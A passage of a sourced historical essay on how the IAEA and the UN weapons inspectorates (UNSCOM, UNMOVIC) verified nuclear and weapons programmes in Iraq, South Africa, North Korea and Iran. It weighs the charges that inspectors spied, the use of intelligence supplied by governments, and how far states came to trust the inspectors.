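Other rules protect the inspected state's secrets. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state can keep sensitive designs on its own premises for inspectors to study there. The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state, except for specific information that its Board of Governors needs. The Board consists of 35 governments, which may include the inspected state's adversaries.

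A state can also refuse individual inspectors. The agency's head, the Director General, sends the state each candidate's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and the state has 30 days to reply. It can later ask the agency to withdraw an inspector it has accepted, as Iran did with several experienced inspectors in 2023. Some governments have refused all inspectors of certain nationalities. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board, but by then the state may have removed the inspectors who knew its plants best.

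These rules limit the harm a dishonest inspector could do, but they also make it hard to find material a state has not declared. INFCIRC/153 allowed "special inspections" at other places when a state's information was inadequate, but the agency had to consult the state first. Before 1991, the agency had never used this power to look for an undeclared site.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the NPT and accepted safeguards, but Israel did not think they were enough. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that was subject to the agency's inspections. The UN Security Council condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the safeguards system.

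Through the 1980s, inspectors kept visiting the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where Osirak had stood. They checked the fuel of Iraq's research reactors, some of it highly enriched uranium that could be used in a bomb. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they found all of it in place.

Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in other buildings on the same site and at plants that Iraq had never declared. After the invasion of Kuwait, they began a crash project to make a single bomb from the safeguarded fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors discovered the enrichment programme only after Iraq's defeat, when the Security Council gave the agency and a new UN special commission much stronger powers. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away parts of the enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to the programme the next month. It did not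 disclose the crash project until 1995.

The agency's accounts had been correct, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. Governments had still taken its reports as some assurance that Iraq was not building a bomb. The agency's defenders could reasonably say that governments had written the rules to keep inspectors away from anything undeclared, and that intelligence agencies, which had no such rules, had also missed most of the programme. But the episode gave anyone who already doubted the agency, as Israel did, a strong argument that its clean reports meant little.

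### What the Additional Protocol widened

Member states responded by changing what the agency looked for. According to an IAEA (2013) report, the Board asked the Director General between 1991 and 1993 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In May 1997 the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis, says the protocol is meant to improve the agency's ability to detect secret nuclear programmes.

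Under the protocol, a state has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can also visit places beyond the strategic points, which the agency calls complementary access. They can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles may reveal whether someone has enriched uranium there. A state that wants to refuse an inspector has to object within three months, or the agency treats its silence as consent.

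The protocol still protects the host state. The state can cover equipment or arrange a route that keeps trade secrets out of view, and the agency may not use complementary access as a routine check on everything the state has declared. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* puts the notice for complementary access visits at 24 hours or less, and sometimes only two hours. The agency made 183 of these visits that year, out of 3,011 field verifications.

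Joining is voluntary, and the decision affects what the agency can say about a state. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, summarises the conclusions for 2024:

| States | Number | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and an Additional Protocol | 137 | For 75, all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use; for 61, declared material did; for one, no conclusion |
| Full safeguards only | 45 | For 31, declared material stayed in peaceful use; for 14, no conclusion |
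| Outside the NPT, with safeguards on certain items | 3 | The items under safeguards stayed in peaceful use |
| Nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards at 10 selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| No full safeguards agreement in force | 3 | No conclusion |

Even with the protocol, the agency was willing to say for only 75 states that nothing was missing from their declarations. It also stopped drawing any conclusion about 15 states that still had an old exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material, explaining that the exemption limited its ability to carry out checks there. Withdrawing an assurance it could no longer support is some evidence of honesty, although the agency had little to lose by doing so with such small programmes.

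### Who controls the agency and who pays

The agency answers to governments collectively. Each year the outgoing Board chooses 13 of the next Board's 35 members, largely for their nuclear expertise. The General Conference, in which all 180 member states have a vote, elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The Board appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval, and the Conference also approves the budget.

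The Board can curtail assistance to a state and report it to the Security Council if it finds that the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. The state can take most disputes under its agreement to arbitration, but it cannot contest this finding there. No government has a veto on the Board, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states has one in the Security Council and can use it to protect itself or an ally from punishment. A Board resolution published by the IAEA (2026) repeated an earlier call for Iran to "urgently remedy its non-compliance", which shows how long a state can go without acting on a finding.

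This kind of accountability lets an inspected state argue its case before a body where it probably has some friends, but its adversaries may also sit on that body and help choose the person who runs the inspections.

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39 per cent of the operating budget that members fund. Member states rejected a 3.8 per cent increase to cover inflation. A further €40.2 million of verification work depends on voluntary contributions.

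Members' shares of the regular budget follow a scale similar to the UN's, and the United States has long paid about a quarter. Large contributors can pressure the agency by withholding money, as the United States did in 1982 after the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. Late payment is a more common problem. *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025.

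The IAEA counts a core group of more than 275 inspectors, while heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the number as 350. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals that year. In 2023 it recorded 14,302 days of fieldwork, or about four and a half days per verification.

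### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa gave the agency an unusual chance to check whether a declaration was complete. Its government had secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in July 1991. When inspectors arrived that November, they had not been officially told about the bombs. They had to work out whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made.

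The agency's inspectors reviewed years of daily operating records from the enrichment plant and compared the amount of uranium it could have enriched with the stock South Africa had declared. At first the figures did not match, and some American officials suspected that South Africa was holding material back. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The agency then added weapons specialists to its team, visited the places where South Africans had designed, built and stored them, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable.

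The inspectors found no sign that South Africa had kept any of the bombs or their uranium. They could not check everything, because officials had destroyed most of the design documents before the announcement. The agency concluded only in 2010 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

This was good evidence of competence, and it seems to have impressed other governments. When African states drafted a treaty making their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone, they gave the agency a role in verifying the dismantling of nuclear weapons. NTI traces that role to the South African case. But the test was easier than the one in Iraq, because South Africa wanted the world to believe it and had offered inspectors access to almost any place they asked to see. The agency's success there gave Israel or the United States little evidence about whether it could catch a government that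 was still hiding something.

### Aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger

The agency's inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away, while the United States was preparing for war. Two pieces of evidence supported the American claim that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, although specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Inspectors visited the rocket factory, interviewed engineers and went through purchase records and design drawings. They particularly wanted to know why a simple rocket would need such precise tubes. They found that Iraq had been copying a rocket of the same diameter and had tightened the specifications while trying to make it more accurate.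 They also concluded that the tubes would have been hard to turn into working centrifuges.

The other claim was that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The agency asked for the evidence and, in February 2003, received copies of supposed letters between the two governments. Its staff soon found mistakes that they could check on the internet. One letter, dated 2000, had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic". He said that after three months of inspections the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

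The invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to restart it. The group accepted that the tubes were probably for rockets and found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad since 1991. An official British review the same year still defended the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, citing other intelligence, but did not defend the letters.

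### Whether being right earned trust

Four days before the invasion, the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. Cheney cited the agency's record in Iraq, saying it had "consistently underestimated or missed what it was Saddam Hussein was doing". The failure before 1991 was therefore still hurting the agency twelve years later, despite its work in South Africa and its new inspection methods.

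The invasion is weaker evidence about trust in the agency than what followed, because Washington had other reasons for war, including claims about chemical and biological weapons. A more trusted agency might not have prevented it. In July 2003 the White House conceded that President George W. Bush should not have used the African uranium claim in a speech that January. Yet heise online notes that the Bush administration wiretapped ElBaradei because it thought him too lenient towards Iran. The administration also opposed giving him a third term but found little support on the Board, which reappointed him in 2005. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize later that year.

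The agency's reputation probably improved, but mostly among governments that had not been its harshest critics. Its analysis of the tubes and letters showed competence, but by then Washington was complaining about ElBaradei's judgement and sympathies. A correct finding about Iraq could not settle that complaint, because to hostile officials an inspector who correctly reports that there is no weapons programme can look much like one who is inclined to say so anyway.

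After the invasion of Iraq, other states might believe the agency's reports and still see no benefit in letting its inspectors in. Iraq had let the inspectors back in and they had found no nuclear programme, but the United States invaded anyway. North Korea's government said in April 2003 that disarming through inspections brought on war instead of preventing it.

### One set of rules for most states, another for five

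The agency also faces a complaint about fairness that is older than any of these episodes. The NPT requires safeguards only in states without nuclear weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to this during the 1967 negotiations, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. Their industries feared that inspections would cost them money and expose trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem.

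That December, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the agency. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980, and the other four nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar offers. Each of the five can exclude its military sites, and in 2024 the agency applied safeguards at only ten selected facilities across the five countries.

The usual reply is that safeguards exist to detect a state secretly making nuclear weapons, and these five states already have them. Inspectors are scarce, and if they showed that an American power station had not supplied a bomb, other countries would learn almost nothing about how many bombs America has. Non-nuclear states also benefit from the system, because the agency checks their neighbours and rivals under the same rules.

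This is a good argument about how to use inspectors, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The five also promised in the NPT to negotiate towards nuclear disarmament, and the agency has no general power to check their progress. Brazil has refused to accept an Additional Protocol until the five do more to disarm, and Egypt objects to taking on further obligations while Israel remains outside the treaty. The unequal rules therefore limit the agency's access to places it would like to see. The United States could answer a Soviet refusal at Votkinsk by restricting Soviet inspectors in Utah. A non-nuclear state that thinks the agency has treated it unfairly has no such response. It can only admit fewer inspectors or leave the treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in January 2003.

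## UN weapons inspectors in Iraq and the charge of spying

Iraq had neither option after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. That April the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons, supervise their destruction and monitor Iraqi industry to make sure they were not rebuilt. The International Atomic Energy Agency did the nuclear work. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and economic sanctions would stay in force until the weapons were gone.

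But UNSCOM had almost no staff of its own, so over the next seven years it borrowed people, aircraft and listening equipment from governments, including one that wanted to overthrow the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein. Iraq accused the inspectors of spying, and by 1999 there was good evidence that some of them had spied.

### Borrowed staff and aircraft

Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran UNSCOM until 1997, defended borrowing staff from governments in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), saying the Security Council had wanted an efficient operation and no permanent bureaucracy. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that inspectors had to sign a contract promising never to tell their own governments what they found. Those governments still paid many of them. Even UNSCOM's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, recalled in a United Nations oral history that the British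 Foreign Office had found him the job and paid him to do it.

The arrangement might have worked if Iraq had declared its weapons honestly. In Frontline's American television documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999), the former inspector Scott Ritter described a standoff in July 1992, when a team surrounded the agriculture ministry in Baghdad after a tip that it held an archive of weapons documents. Iraqi officials refused to let them in. Crowds pelted the inspectors' cars for days, and someone tried to stab an inspector through a car window. The Security Council did nothing, and the team withdrew. When inspectors got inside weeks later, they found empty rooms.

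UNSCOM could no longer count on the Security Council to get it into sites that Iraq had closed, so it needed better information about where to look. The United States lent it a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, and supplied satellite photographs. But the UN had nobody trained to read such pictures, and the people who did that work were employed by intelligence agencies. Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines, had joined in 1991 to help build a small analysis unit. By Butler's count, TIME reported, at least 40 other countries also contributed, and Russia sent a senior KGB officer. So Iraq was right that there were intelligence officers among the inspectors, but it could not know whether they were working for UNSCOM or for their own governments.

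Ritter thought the CIA's help with the photographs was inadequate. From 1995, with permission from Ekéus and Washington, he took U-2 film to Israel, whose analysts could sometimes say who worked in a particular building or what had been delivered there. An Israeli tip that year led divers to dozens of missile gyroscopes that Iraqis had dumped in the Tigris. In return, Israel saw American pictures of a country that had fired missiles at it in 1991. UNSCOM kept the arrangement secret because Iraq could have used it as proof that the inspectors were helping its enemies.

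### Listening to Saddam's guards

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, fled to Jordan and described how Iraq was hiding its weapons. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard did most of the hiding. They also protected Saddam, and used the same coded radio frequencies for both jobs. Anyone who monitored those frequencies for information about hidden weapons would therefore also learn how to find Saddam.

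Ekéus approved the eavesdropping anyway in 1996. Klevnas, in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, reproduced a Washington Post article on how it worked. Inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders around Iraq, then sent the recordings to Israel, Britain or the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings that a team was on its way and orders to hide things. The messages were decoded too late to act on, but they helped UNSCOM understand how the concealment worked.

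At this stage UNSCOM could reasonably say it was doing its job. The Council had told member states to help it, and Ekéus had warned Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might produce information about Saddam's security. Ritter told Lynch that when his team heard anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But foreign agencies were decoding the recordings, and UNSCOM could not make them discard what they heard.

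In March 1998, after Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, had succeeded Ekéus, the United States took over the eavesdropping. Iraqi soldiers might have searched an inspector's backpack at any time, and TIME reported that the British were tired of recordings that were 99 per cent useless. American military intelligence agents entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service.

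Washington now chose which frequencies to record and let only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, see the results. It kept some material for itself, including anything that might help destabilise the Iraqi government. Israel had provided complete transcripts, but the NSA returned only partial ones. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to see the raw material.

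### Antennas in the camera relays

*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999), which cites American officials and documents, describes a second American operation that had nothing to do with UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, mainly video cameras, covered more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the system began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that could pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops.

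American officials had considered the risk that discovery would discredit international inspections, but decided that discovery was unlikely. They did not tell Ekéus or Butler, because they did not want their access to Iraqi military messages to depend on "a multinational body". The CIA did tell Duelfer, so that headquarters would not interfere. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and guessed that Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building. Britain intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the NSA about it, apparently without getting an answer.

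Ekéus at first doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. He later told Frontline that the operation showed "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler asked colleagues whether he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

Ritter also suspected that the CIA had used an inspection to help a coup. He told Frontline that nine CIA covert operatives were on his team in June 1996 when it inspected Special Republican Guard sites. The United States was then encouraging members of that force to overthrow Saddam. Iraqi agents had already infiltrated the plot, and one Iraqi told Ritter that the Americans were using his team to support it. Ritter denied this at the time, and later said he had no direct evidence for it.

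| Claim | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM listened to Saddam's security forces | American and UN officials confirmed it in January 1999 | Ekéus said UN inspectors ran the operation |
| The United States took control in 1998 and kept some of the material | American officials confirmed it | Butler denied handing over control; Washington said it shared everything relevant |
| Americans hid antennas in the camera relays | Officials who spoke anonymously, and documents | The US government would neither confirm nor deny it |
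| The CIA used an inspection to support a coup | Ritter's suspicion, based on the timing and the people involved | American officials denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the regime |
| Inspection data helped to choose bombing targets in 1998 | Ritter's inference from what the bombs hit | Butler strongly doubted it |

The American denials also changed. In January 1999 a senior official said that everyone the United States had placed in UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM. When Gellman interviewed government spokesmen for the March article, they declined to repeat such a categorical denial.

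### How Ekéus and Butler handled Washington

Ritter thought the two chairmen, Ekéus and Butler, differed mainly in how much they trusted the Americans. By his account, Ekéus took everything Washington did "with a grain of salt" and insisted that he alone was in charge. In 1991, for instance, Ekéus stopped American team leaders from reporting their findings directly to Washington. Ritter said Butler trusted the Americans too much and let them decide which inspections to cancel.

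Ritter was hardly a neutral witness. He resigned in August 1998 after Butler postponed his plan to search the ruling party's headquarters, and the FBI was investigating his dealings with Israel. Butler replied that some of Ritter's plans would have failed and caused political damage. But Hatt (2001), a calmer observer, also saw a decline. *Misunderestimated Arms Control* draws on Hatt's three years as a British member of UNSCOM's board of commissioners. Hatt praised Ekéus for keeping to the mandate and thought the later leadership sometimes seemed to want to solve all of Iraq's problems.

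Ekéus was also more willing to annoy Washington. In 1996 he and Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, agreed on rules for visiting sensitive sites. The United States regarded this as a concession, according to the Washington Institute. But the hidden antennas were installed while Ekéus was in charge. Although he could refuse an American request, he had no independent engineers to check what American technicians had built.

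Butler's job was harder in at least one respect, because American policy left Iraq with less to gain from satisfying the inspectors and more reason to worry about what they learned. In March 1997, shortly before he took over, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, gave a speech that Ritter took to mean that sanctions would stay until Saddam fell, even if Iraq disarmed. In October 1998, President Bill Clinton signed a law to fund Saddam's opponents.

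### The bombing and the end of inspections

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was still blocking inspections, and he withdrew his staff. American and British aircraft and missiles then struck Iraq for four days without the Security Council's approval. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that one of the main targets was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad. The attackers also hit the headquarters of the Special Security Organization and the home of the official who ran the concealment effort.

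Ritter believed that the Americans had used his inspections to help choose the targets. At a barracks in Tikrit, he said, the bombs struck the buildings where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept, and only his team had known about them. Butler thought the Pentagon had too many other sources to rely on any one. American officials conceded to TIME that the intercepts could have provided details about possible targets, but said that they had "helped us only moderately". The intercepts therefore probably contributed something, though nobody has shown that they changed what the Americans bombed, and Iraq would have had little reason to care whether they did.

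The newspaper reports began three weeks later. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) described an argument over who had leaked the story. Washington blamed the office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, where some officials wanted Butler replaced. Annan's spokesman said he had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence. China, France and Russia were already angry about the bombing and about Butler. Butler announced in February that he would leave in June, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

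### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

The Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador, what should happen next. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the nuclear agency. In March 1999 the panel reported that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone but that important gaps remained, especially over biological weapons. It wanted monitoring to be at least as intrusive as before, but carried out by UN employees wherever possible. It also wanted intelligence agencies to give the inspectors information without getting any back.

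That December the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. Annan first proposed Ekéus as its head, with strong American support, but the Council could not agree on him. It chose Hans Blix, a Swede who had run the nuclear agency for 16 years.

Blix's plan, published by the United Nations (2000), changed who employed the inspectors. The UN would pay most of them, and the UN Charter forbade them to take instructions from any government. Blix could accept government-paid experts only in special circumstances. He told RFE/RL that he would immediately fire anyone who followed orders from home. UNMOVIC would also install and maintain its own equipment, which removed the access that the American technicians had used.

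Intelligence could enter UNMOVIC only through Blix or a single office, whose head would assess it and share it with people Blix chose. It had to concern banned weapons, and the flow "must be one-way only", so UNMOVIC would give nothing in return. Inspectors could still ask a government to clarify a tip or tell it what sort of information they needed. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000), Blix said that the government supplying a tip would decide whether inspectors could act on it, since a visit to the site might expose the source.

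The Council also watched the new body more closely. Blix had to report every three months and consult a College of Commissioners on his reports and important policy decisions. The college included people from all five permanent members, and it could advise him but not overrule him.

Critics thought these changes would weaken the inspections. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that governments needed to hear what inspectors had found. For example, if a defector's tips kept proving false, the agency handling the defector should know before it passed on more. Governments could also use the findings to prosecute companies that had broken export laws. The institute wanted a controlled exchange of relevant information, which it distinguished from spying.

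This was a fair description of good intelligence work, but after 1999 it would have been hard to convince Iraq that an exchange would stay within its limits. A ban on giving anything back was at least easier to explain and enforce, and tips still arrived. One led UNMOVIC to a stash of documents in early 2003, during the short period of inspections that correctly found no revived nuclear programme.

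Ekéus worried instead that a new inspectorate could look successful simply by searching less. He said UNSCOM's routine monitoring had caused few quarrels with Iraq, while its searches for hidden weapons had caused many. The Washington Institute complained that the Council now put more effort into supervising the chairman than into controlling Iraq. UNMOVIC also lacked much of its predecessor's experience, because about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000.

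### Whether there was trust to destroy

Ritter blamed the United States and Butler for UNSCOM's end. He argued that Iraqi obstruction could not explain why the commission collapsed in its eighth year, since it had survived seven years of it. UNSCOM once had broad support. In September 1991 Iraqi officials held an inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not give up photographs of nuclear documents. David Kay, who led the team, recalled that Cuba and Yemen, neither friendly to Washington, were the first to back the team in the Security Council. Britain's Iraq Inquiry later found that the decision to replace UNSCOM reflected allegations of bias and spying.

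Kay and Hatt blame Iraq, which had started hiding weapons before UNSCOM had any scanners or relay stations. Iraq denied until 1995 that it had a biological weapons programme. That year UNSCOM reported extensive evidence of one, apparently before Kamel defected. Inspectors later buried 17 tons of growth medium for bacteria and blew up Al Hakam, the factory where Iraq had produced anthrax. UNSCOM also destroyed or made harmless 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Hatt says it eliminated more banned weaponry than the Gulf War bombing had. Iraq therefore had good reason to obstruct even honest inspectors.

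UNMOVIC provides a partial test of these explanations. It removed most of the grounds for the spying charge, yet Iraq refused to admit its inspectors until November 2002, when it was under threat of an American invasion. Until then, Iraq mainly demanded an end to sanctions, the bombing and the no-fly zones enforced by American and British aircraft. Spying was therefore probably not Iraq's main reason for keeping inspectors out.

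The charge of spying did more damage in the Security Council, where it gave China, France and Russia a strong argument against a commission they already wanted to replace. They had commercial reasons to want sanctions lifted, but they could now make their case in public without relying on those reasons. Ritter's argument also overlooks this loss of support, which made the same Iraqi obstruction much harder to overcome in 1998 than in 1991.

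Iraq's fear of the inspectors was at least partly genuine. In *Some long-term effects of UNSCOM* (2021), Duelfer wrote that UNSCOM had been right to call Iraq's chemical declarations incomplete, but that the errors were arguably too small to matter militarily. By the late 1990s Iraq was probably hiding less than the inspectors thought, while the danger to Saddam was real. The Americans had hidden their antennas in the routine monitoring system, the one part of the inspections that Iraq had more or less accepted.

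## The nuclear agency in Iran and intelligence from Iran's enemies

While UNSCOM was borrowing a spy plane and photo analysts for Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency was using American satellite pictures in North Korea. In May 1992 North Korea gave the agency its first list of nuclear material and plants. It declared less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples to check this. One former inspector says in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections from an American government laboratory, that the North Koreans let the team wipe surfaces freely because they did not know how much the dust could reveal.

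The samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. In a briefing to the UN Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix, then the agency's head, compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match". North Korea had apparently separated plutonium several times and not declared all of it, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

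The missing waste could help answer that, and it was harder to hide than the plutonium, since each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. The United States gave the agency pictures of two likely storage sites. Agency officials had already visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a single-storey building with military equipment inside. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since buried. At the other site, someone had covered the ground with earth, removed the road and planted trees. Officials also visited a third site that September and ruled it out because they were convinced it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

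North Korea said both suspected stores were military and refused to let the agency take samples. In February 1993 Blix demanded a special inspection and showed the pictures to the agency's Board of Governors in a closed session. The Board backed him without a vote. Two weeks later, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, but the agency never got its samples.

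Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, called the pictures a "useful precedent for IAEA access to national intelligence". It was a good case for setting a precedent because the agency's own laboratory results had raised the question before it turned to the pictures, and because Board members could look at the pictures themselves. Intelligence about Iran was usually harder to check.

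### Why governments hold intelligence back

An inspectorate that refuses intelligence will probably miss hidden sites, as the agency did in Iraq before 1991. But most of the intelligence it accepts will come from the inspected state's enemies, and that state may conclude that the inspectors work for them.

A government that shares intelligence also risks exposing its sources, as American officials feared when they raised complaints with the Soviets. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. Revealing a violation helps to get it punished, but the violator may then change its radio channels, move a site or arrest an informant. After the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, the head of the CIA circulated a study that found the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978 the United States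 had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme but did not disclose them.

On this account, a government shares intelligence about a violation when it values exposing the violation more than the sources it might lose. An international organisation can reduce that risk by acting as a "bank vault", using the information while showing it to few people. This argument conflicts with the usual view that such organisations help states cooperate by making information more widely available.

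In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) collected new data, partly from declassified CIA files, on the intelligence that governments had disclosed to the nuclear agency, and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments gave it more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The first result is good evidence that confidentiality can win over the governments that supply information. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret, because the agency also gained new sampling methods and wider inspection rights after 1991, which may have discouraged secret building. Some governments may also have become better at hiding facilities.

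Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that governments with good intelligence gain influence by choosing what to disclose. These governments can report a rival's hidden plant and keep quiet about an ally's. Even if every tip were true, the agency would still spend most of its time on the enemies of a few countries with good intelligence.

### "Intelligence-driven" inspections

Acton says that arms control agreements generally let governments share intelligence with inspectors, and that the practice seems to have grown during the agency's investigation of Iran. He considers it risky for both sides but essential, and wants it to become more common and less controversial.

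*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes what could go wrong. In November 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded Mohamed ElBaradei as Director General, reported that Iran appeared to have worked on nuclear weapons. Part of his evidence came from member states' intelligence. A year later, the Associated Press published a leaked Iranian graph with calculations of a bomb's explosive yield, saying the leak came from officials of a country that wanted Iran's programme stopped. After talking to people who might know, Hibbs thought the agency had probably already seen the graph and argued internally about whether it was genuine.

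Governments often hide how good their cameras are by blurring pictures before handing them over, which makes the pictures harder to authenticate. Hibbs advised the agency to vet such material rigorously, guard it against leaks and explain to all member states how it would be used. He also urged the agency to deal with Russia's objections. The agency called its new approach "information-driven", but Russian diplomats called it "intelligence-driven" and worried that bad information would give the United States an excuse to interfere in countries friendly to Moscow. Iran's ambassador adopted the phrase and said that Western governments wanted to enter other countries' "national security domain" without restrictions.

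Some outsiders suspected that the documents about Iran were forged. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* asked whether governments that had sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, and perhaps had its scientists killed, would have hesitated to fabricate documents. That record was a reasonable ground for suspicion, especially after the false letters about uranium from Niger, but not evidence that anyone had forged the Iranian material.

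### The documents from the Tehran warehouse

In July 2015 Iran accepted more inspections and tight limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. That December the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, but that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. The agency's Board then closed the investigation.

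On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in Tehran and cut open its safes. They took 55,000 pages of documents and 183 compact discs. *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 deal, describes files showing that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to build five warheads. The files also recorded what Iranian officials had told inspectors, so that the officials would repeat the same story at every meeting. Scholars at Harvard's Belfer Center who studied the archive agreed that the agency's 2015 assessment had been wrong.

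Binyamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, presented the documents on television that April. Eight days later Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran called the documents fake. According to FDD, American and British intelligence officials thought they were genuine, but those officials work for allies of Israel. Israel had taken only part of the archive, which its officials put at 20 to 50 per cent, so outsiders could not tell what the rest contained.

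Amano responded that the agency took no information at face value. In September 2018 Netanyahu named a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, and said that Iran was already emptying it. Inspectors did not go there until 2019, but they still found traces of uranium that Iran had never declared. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two more sites for months. They later found uranium particles at both, and in 2023 the agency said it had no further questions about one of the sites.

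FDD accused the agency of moving slowly to protect the 2015 deal. The delay at Turquzabad certainly did harm, but the agency did follow up the Israeli information, and in a defensible way. It used Israel's documents to decide where to look and based its findings largely on samples its own inspectors took. This was close to the North Korean precedent, except that the tip came first.

The agency did not control how else the archive was used. Netanyahu had told his audience to remember the name of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the head of the old weapons programme. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh near Tehran in November 2020, apparently with a remote-controlled machine gun, and Iran blamed Israel. The Iranian parliament then passed a law reducing inspections, and in February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

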